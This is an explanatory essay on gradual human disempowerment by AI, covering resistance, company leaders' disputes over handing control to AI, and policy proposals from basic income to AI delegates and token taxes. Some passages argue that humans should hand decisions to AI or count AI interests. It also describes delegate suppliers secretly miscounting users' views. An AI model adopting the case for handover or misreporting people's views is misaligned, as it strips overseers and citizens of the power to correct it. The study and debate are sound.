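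The critic then supposed that the second company had to pause for a month to make its AI safe, and that its starting position was equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. The pause would reduce its chance of winning from one in two to one in three, because it would have to start more than a month ahead. If the safety work succeeded half the time, people would keep control in one case out of six. The pause is a serious handicap, but the critic expected companies to need it only once. The paper's defender expected them to need it again with each generation of AI, in which case careful companies would keep losing ground.

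### Would people fight back?

People other than leaders could also change course. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues contains only feedback that makes matters worse, such as automated companies lobbying for laws that favour them. Jedlička argues that real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, as when people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, or when governments reverse their policies.

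Jedlička expects people whose income depends on the AI industry to defend it, and people who have lost jobs or independence to oppose it. Many of the people at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers whom machines replaced in the past. Countries would also respond differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy. Jedlička therefore thinks several different paths are more likely than a single worldwide decline.

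People might even react before AI was capable enough to replace them. Jedlička calls this reaction a "social singularity" if it is strong enough to change the direction of AI development. If enough people believed a prediction that they would lose control, their reaction could then stop it from coming true.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect rich companies to turn policy and public opinion against it. They also expect that states with AI could suppress an uprising, because such states would not depend on workers or soldiers who might refuse to cooperate.

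England's machine-breakers give some support to each side. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, destroyed machines in the Midlands and the north. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the industry kept mechanising. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers attacked threshing machines across southern England. The courts punished them harshly too, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. These labourers had little bargaining power, because the region had more of them than its farms needed, but they slowed the technology by making the machines dangerous to own. That would be harder to do against guarded data centres and automated surveillance.

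The timing of public pressure could matter as much as its strength. Suppose the number of people angry enough to protest rises with the share of workers AI has replaced, while a protest's economic force depends on the share who still work and could strike in support. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.09 when AI has replaced 10% of workers, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. In this very rough model, pressure peaks halfway through the transition and then declines. A slow transition would give people years to use that pressure, while a fast one might be nearly over before they had organised. Votes would add pressure that did not decline in this way, if officials still carried out the results.

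Jedlička grants that the authorities might crush a revolt, which could strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. Events could also follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. The critique therefore makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but gives much less reason to think people would win.

### Would losing control be bad?

When Kulveit and colleagues posted a summary of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing. Barnett pointed out that few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy, because many aristocrats continued to live well and millions of other people gained. Barnett also argued that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, in which case their gains should count too.

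Barnett expects laws to protect people in such a world. Any one person is already far weaker than the rest of society, yet most people do not live in fear of it, because the law protects their lives and property. Retired people can live comfortably on what they own without working.

Another reader asked how people could hold much more capable AI systems to such laws, since chimpanzees could never have passed a law to keep humans out of their forests. The comparison with a single weak person also overlooks that other people support laws against theft and murder partly because they need the same protection themselves. AI systems might want secure property rights for their own dealings without needing to extend them to humans. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, and if they don't, people would have given up their influence for nobody's benefit.

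Davidson makes a different case for handing over control, which does not require AI to have interests of its own. In Davidson's view, humans are "selfish, close-minded, incompetent", and AI that shared people's aims could pursue them better than people do. People might then get more of what they wanted while making almost none of the decisions. Davidson compares leaving major decisions to humans in such a world with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and suggests that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

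The main reply is that people could no longer correct a mistake. Suppose human governments get one major decision in ten wrong but later reverse nine out of ten of those errors, so that one decision in a hundred does lasting harm. If AI got only one decision in a hundred wrong but nobody could reverse it, lasting harm would be just as common. AI could notice and fix many of its own errors, such as a bad forecast. But it would be much less likely to fix an error about what people value, because by its own standards nothing would have gone wrong.

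This argument counts more against permanent handovers than against delegation. A city could let AI run its buses for years and still take the job back, as long as it kept people who knew how to run them and a council with the authority to decide. Davidson also wants strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned before people rely on it this much. The remaining dispute is whether any amount of evidence would justify giving up the power to reverse the decision.

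### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued about this in public. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

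Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Executives at other companies had been arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

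On the day the report appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

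Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks mostly concerned particular uses of AI, which fits the distinction he drew, but he had gone further in a 2024 essay, describing a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems think makes sense to reward.

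Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The statement also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". All these companies compete for customers and face growing public hostility to AI, so their leaders have reasons to sound reassuring whatever they privately expect.

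Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October that much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. He said that people who expect this do not all think it is good, but they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged his listeners to reject that view. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) and stated that the opinions were his own.

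Amodei and Altman both publicly reject government by AI. They say much less about how many separate tasks a government could automate before the result was effectively government by AI. A tax office might use AI to choose whom to audit, then to calculate what they owe, and later to judge their appeals. Amodei might accept each step on its own, and nobody would have decided to let AI govern. But a taxpayer with a complaint would no longer reach a person who could change the outcome.

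## What could keep people influential without work?

Governments could guarantee that a human official hears tax appeals. They could also pay everyone an income, share out the ownership of AI companies, or give workers a vote on how their employers use AI. To compare such proposals, it helps to ask whether each gives people money or bargaining power, who can revoke it, and whether it would survive competition between firms and between countries.

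| Proposal | What people get | Who can revoke it | Would it survive competition? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments or a basic income | Money | The legislature, in an ordinary budget | Partly, since companies and investors who fund it can move | Small payments in Alaska and the Marshall Islands |
| Public stake in AI companies | Money for people, shareholder votes for the government | The legislature, or a court | Partly, since new companies can start abroad | US Senate bill |
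| Shares for individuals | Money and a small vote | Hard for a government to take, but easy to sell | Fairly well | Ideas only, for AI companies |
| Tax on each use of AI (a "token tax") | Money, through the government | The legislature | Better than a tax on producers, but other countries may retaliate | Research proposal |
| Required human decision-makers | Bargaining power for the people in those jobs | The legislature | Less well as AI improves | EU law covers some decisions |
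| Limits on what AI may own | Neither directly, but wealth stays in human hands | The legislature | Poorly, unless countries cooperate | Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personhood |
| Worker votes and ownership | Both, mostly for people with jobs | The legislature | Partly | Law in Germany, wider proposals in Spain |
| AI delegates that negotiate for people | Better negotiating, but nothing new to withhold | The supplier | Probably | Experiments |

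Cash is the simplest of these to provide, and Alaska shows how easily a government can cut it.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state cannot spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but it can spend the income.

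A statutory formula assigns half of 21% of the fund's net income over five years to dividends and divides the money equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, the formula would assign $2.1 billion to dividends, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people.

In 2016 Alaska's legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. But the state had a multibillion-dollar deficit that lawmakers had not agreed how to close (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*). Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and each resident received $1,022. The legislature never voted on whether to override the veto.

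Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature reserve money for dividends permanently, so that the governor could not veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). The state constitution forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, and the court held that the amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund. The legislature therefore has to approve dividends every year, and the governor can cut them. Wielechowski responded that the constitution should protect the dividend, iNFOnews.ca reported.

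Walker's cut was the first of many. In 2017 the legislature itself reduced the dividend, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017). Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, writes in *Once you see the math on this, you can't unsee it* that the legislature has since closed its deficits mostly by cutting the dividend. In October 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans began to receive $1,000 each, plus $200 towards energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Keithley calculates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that the formula would have given them about $3,900 each.

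Alaskans could vote throughout this period, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised a full dividend, but the legislature kept paying less. Voters also wanted schools and roads, and Alaska has no state income tax to pay for them. A new tax would have required people to file returns and hand over money, which they could resist. The state could cut the dividend simply by sending smaller payments, and recipients had nothing to withhold in return.

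Votes probably did keep Alaska's dividend from disappearing. Most Alaskans also have other income, and people who lived entirely on such a payment would fight harder for it. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, which has survived every budget crisis. Alaska's experience suggests that people without bargaining power should want a constitution to protect their payments, so that a legislature cannot cut them in a bad year.

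### Paying for a basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The Marshall Islands began one in late 2025, paying citizens about $200 a quarter from a trust fund that the United States helped finance. An income large enough to live on would cost far more.

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) modelled how much of that cost a tax on AI could cover in the United States. They treated AI as a kind of capital, such as specialised chips, and taxed the income it earns. Raising that tax from 27% to 92%, the rate that brings in the most money, would fund only about $300 more per person each year, because AI is still a small share of capital.

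They then modelled paying each person $12,000 a year, about a fifth of the average worker's income. Even if AI cost half as much, which would encourage firms to buy more of it, the government would need to tax AI income at 84% and raise the consumption tax from 6.4% to 28%. Output would fall by about 5%. Low-skill workers would benefit as much as they would from a 3.7% rise in consumption, while business owners would lose the equivalent of 8.2% of theirs.

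These results come from data up to 2024, in which AI mostly complemented skilled workers. If AI replaced most workers, there would be far more AI income to tax, but many more people would depend on the payment. They would also depend on a government that no longer needed their work, which is the burden shifting Kulveit warned about.

### Stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A national fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to the public and provide money for needs such as housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

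Half of Anthropic was worth about $750 billion when the company went public in November, or roughly $2,200 per American. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, everyone would get about $90. Several such companies would have to grow many times larger before their dividends could replace wages.

The bill would also give the government votes and board seats, according to IANS's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A seven-member commission would oversee the fund. The report warns that companies or their shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. Donald Trump has also discussed public stakes with AI companies, though by July nobody had released details.

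These stakes would give bargaining power to the government, which people could influence only through elections. The government would also earn more when AI companies did, including when they sold systems that replaced workers. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want public investment as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Norway's oil fund shows that a state can manage a large stake honestly, but Norway's government still depends on its citizens' work and taxes.

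Shares given directly to people would be harder for a government to take back, but people might sell them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of investors gained control of valuable firms. In 1971, the US Congress settled land claims by making Alaska Natives shareholders in new regional and village corporations. The shareholders elect the directors but generally cannot sell their shares unless a shareholder vote allows it.

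Similar shares in AI companies could give people an income and some control that they could not sell in a hard year. But their votes would have to be able to affect decisions. In Anthropic, for example, seven people hold a majority of the votes, so even millions of small shareholders could not outvote them.

### Taxing the use of AI

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a March 2026 paper by the Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a tax on these charges. In the paper's example of a 10% tax, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents on $1 worth of tokens. Companies below a revenue threshold would pay nothing.

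The company that runs the computers would measure the tax, because it can keep its own records of how much the AI was used. It would check the AI company's figures in up to three stages:

1. It would estimate the number of tokens from the outside, without seeing how the model works.
2. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model. Suppose a company reported 400 tokens for a typical answer when similar models used 1,000. It would pay tax on 1,000.
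3. If neither method worked, outside auditors would inspect the model itself.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two stages reliable. A company could hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning, or secretly switch to a cheaper model. For now, governments would need the third stage, which companies would resist because it exposes their trade secrets. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding such firms through an international register of advanced chips.

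Competition between countries would undermine this tax less than most, because companies would pay it where their customers are. A company could not reduce its bill by moving a data centre abroad, and countries without their own AI companies would still collect revenue. But when European countries taxed digital services in a similar way, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a large group of countries, such as the European Union, could withstand that pressure.

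A bigger weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. Irwin and colleagues exempt AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. A hospital would therefore pay no token tax on AI that replaced its clerks. The tax could raise money from people's own use of AI, but it would do little to make firms keep their workers. The revenue would also go to the government, and people would have to rely on their votes to get a share of it.

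### Requiring a person to decide

Since 2018, EU law has barred companies and public bodies from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, with some exceptions. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this rule to a credit-scoring company whose scores largely determined whether banks would lend. A 2025 Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, though they may use AI for tasks such as scheduling.

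Such rules can give bargaining power to the people who hold the reserved jobs, because they could stop the decisions by striking. The rules also give everyone else a person to complain to. But that person needs enough time and authority to reject a decision. An official who has to review 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

Legislatures can loosen these rules as easily as they pass them. Britain kept the EU's rule after Brexit, but a 2025 law allows most automated decisions if people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because the more money a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that keep such rules may also fall behind those that drop them.

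### Limiting what AI may own

Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, so AI cannot own property there in its own name. It could still control property through a company. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, but they can follow an AI system's advice on every decision.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that AI could run openly provided that identifiable people own them. Each company would have a digital certificate, which its AI manager would use to sign contracts. The manager could also give other AI systems limited permissions, such as buying goods for up to $100. Anyone dealing with the company could check the certificate against a public register. If the company caused harm, a court could take its assets or trace its human owners.

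Arbel and colleagues consider the worry that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and people could still vote to restrict them. This relies on votes remaining effective, and according to the argument for gradual disempowerment, they may not. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that owners might let successful AI managers spend some of a company's money on the AI's own goals, as a kind of salary. Wealth could then pass out of human control even if every company had a human owner. A register would at least let governments see this happening and tax it.

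### Votes and ownership at work

On 2 February 2026 an international committee presented Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, with a report her government had commissioned, *Two Promises to Those Who Work: Voice and Ownership*. The committee recommended giving employees seats on company boards and making it easier for them to own part of the companies they work for. It also wanted works councils, which employees elect to represent them, to help design any AI system their employer uses and to have the right to refuse it. Díaz promised to open talks on the subject, according to #DemocratizingWork's *#DW #15 NEWSLETTER* (2026). Isabelle Ferreras chaired the committee and is a founder of the network behind the newsletter, so the newsletter's description of the report as a breakthrough is not independent.

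A right to refuse AI would give workers bargaining power even if AI could do their jobs. Suppose an AI system would save a hospital $10 million a year. If the hospital's works council could block the system, nurses could demand part of the savings, guaranteed jobs or a limit on how far the system could replace them. But the hospital might lose patients to a cheaper rival, or open its next clinic in a country without works councils.

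Germany has tested a weaker form of these ideas. Employees elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 workers, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Works councils must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. In a 2022 review of research on such laws in Europe, Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer concluded that the laws had no effect or small positive effects on workers and firms. This is evidence against both the fear that worker representation ruins companies and the hope that it transfers much power.

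A government can easily reverse plans for worker ownership, as happened in Sweden. In the 1970s the economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies give union-run funds new shares worth 20% of their profits each year. If a company's yearly profits equalled 10% of its value, the number of shares would grow by 2% a year, and the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. Parliament adopted a much weaker version in the 1980s, and the government elected in 1991 abolished it.

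Workplace rights also depend on having a job. If a hospital replaced 980 of its 1,000 employees with AI, the remaining 20 would elect the works council. The 980 who lost their jobs would have no vote unless the law gave them one or they kept shares in the hospital.

### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI delegates could speak for people who cannot keep up with automated institutions. A delegate would learn a person's views from interviews and past choices. It would then read proposed laws and contracts, tell her which would affect her, and object or negotiate within limits she set. A tenant's delegate, for example, could spot an unlawful rent increase, challenge it and find other tenants with the same complaint.

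Researchers have tested parts of this. A Stanford-led team under Joon Sung Park interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI model of each person. In 2024 the team reported that the models predicted people's answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They found that AI predicted people's policy choices better than assuming that each person agreed with everything their preferred candidate proposed.

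AI can also help groups agree. In a 2024 study, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI write statements intended to win the support of people who disagreed about British politics. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56% of the time. None of these experiments gave AI lasting authority to act for citizens, so they show that AI can describe people's opinions fairly well, but not that it would defend their interests under pressure.

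Richer people might have better AI delegates. In a 2025 study by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, AI agents bargained over the prices of consumer goods. Different models got very different deals for the people they represented, and some agents overspent. A public service could offer everyone the same good delegate, but the government would then supply the system that argued with it on people's behalf.

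Whoever supplies the delegates could also misuse them. Suppose delegates collect the views of 10 million people on a new data centre, and 52% oppose it. If the supplier secretly recorded one opponent in twenty as a supporter, 260,000 people would be counted on the wrong side and recorded opposition would fall to 49.4%. Most users would never notice. People could guard against this by checking what their delegate had said, and the law could require suppliers to put users' interests first, as it requires lawyers to do for their clients. Users would also need to be able to switch suppliers without losing the records from which the delegate learned their views.

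Even a perfectly loyal delegate cannot give people bargaining power they do not have. If a hospital can get a nurse's work from AI for $30,000 a year, even a skilled negotiator will struggle to get the nurse $80,000. Delegates would help most where people still have something to withhold but find it hard to act together, as tenants and customers often do.

### Acting while workers are still needed

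Most of these protections need a government or an employer to agree to them, and both have more reason to agree while they still depend on people. This is the main argument for acting early. Irwin and colleagues apply it to the token tax, which they say governments should pass before losing their incentive to look after citizens. The argument follows Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning that people demanded the vote partly because they expected their power to fade.

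Workers would have to use their present power to win protections that do not depend on it later. Suppose a company promises not to replace its staff, and keeping the promise costs it $3 million a year. A strike would cost it $10 million now but only $2 million in ten years, once AI can do most of the work. The company would then gain by breaking its promise, unless a court could also fine it more than $1 million. A contract that expired within those ten years, like the three-year agreement American screenwriters won in 2023, would not help.

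Dockworkers on the American west coast made a more lasting bargain in 1960. Their union could have fought the machines that were about to transform the ports, but it accepted them in return for employers' promise not to lay off registered dockworkers because of them. Employers also paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Far fewer people work on those docks today, but the union can still shut them down. The deal did much less for casual workers, who had no guarantee of a job.

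Acting early also has drawbacks. People may protect the wrong jobs or make rules that soon look foolish, and these mistakes are hardest to correct when the protections are hardest to repeal. Expensive protections give employers another reason to automate, as Acemoglu and Restrepo found for jobs with unusually high pay. It is also hard to persuade people to make sacrifices to prevent a loss they have not yet suffered.

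### Why people might not unite in time

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use a mathematical model to explain why people whom AI has not yet harmed may fail to support those it has. One side wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers, and the other wants to let it replace them. The workers' side is split into *m* parts and its opponents into *n*, and *s* is the opponents' total strength relative to the workers'. In any single battle, such as a strike or a lawsuit, one part of each side fights, and the workers win with probability:

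*p* = 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*)

The workers win the whole conflict if they get *n* victories ahead, and lose it if they fall *m* behind. Unless *sm* equals *n*, their overall chance of winning is:

*q* = (1 − (*sm*/*n*)^*m*)/(1 − (*sm*/*n*)^(*m*+*n*))

Suppose the opponents are four times as strong but split into ten companies. The workers have a 60% chance if united, 39% if split in two, and only 0.1% if split into five.

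Unity does not always help in the model. If the opponents were only half as strong as the workers, a united movement would win 95% of the time and one split into five parts would win 99.9% of the time, because a divided movement can survive losing a part. Park and Tegmark's case for unity therefore depends on the opponents being strong.

Joining the others has an immediate cost, *c*, and victory brings a benefit, *b*, every year afterwards. If *r* is the rate at which a person discounts the future, she gains by joining when:

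(*b*/*c*) × (*q* if united − *q* if divided)/(e^*r* − 1) > 1

Suppose a nurse's job is still safe, and supporting office workers would cost her $1,000 and unite a movement that is split in two. With a discount rate of 0.1, she gains by supporting them if victory would be worth more than about $490 a year to her. If she cares much less about the future and her discount rate is 0.5, victory would have to be worth more than about $3,040 a year.

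Park and Tegmark use the formula to identify five reasons why people hold back. Some care too little about the future, and some underestimate how much AI will harm them. Others expect to benefit from being replaced. People may also think their opponents are too strong to beat, or so weak that they will lose anyway. Park and Tegmark's main example is digital artists, some of whom dismissed AI art as overhyped in 2022, a year before it improved enough to take their work.

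The young programmers and customer service workers who seem to have lost the most so far have little power to strike, while older colleagues with more power have mostly kept their jobs. The model suggests that these older workers would help the younger ones only if they expected to be replaced too. The supporting evidence is a selection of examples from business campaigns and wars, so the model is better at explaining how older workers could fail to help than at showing how often this happens.

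Park and Tegmark may also make cooperation look too easy, because they assume that any member can veto a larger alliance, so each person's choice decides whether it forms. In a movement of millions, one nurse's $1,000 would change almost nothing, and she could benefit from a victory without paying. Unions reduce this problem by collecting dues and organising members to act together.

The law can also stop workers from helping each other. The United States and Britain ban most strikes in support of workers at another company. Sweden allows them. Tesla's mechanics there went on strike in October 2023 to demand a union contract. In support, dockworkers refused to unload Tesla's cars and postal workers stopped delivering its number plates, but two years later the company still had not signed.
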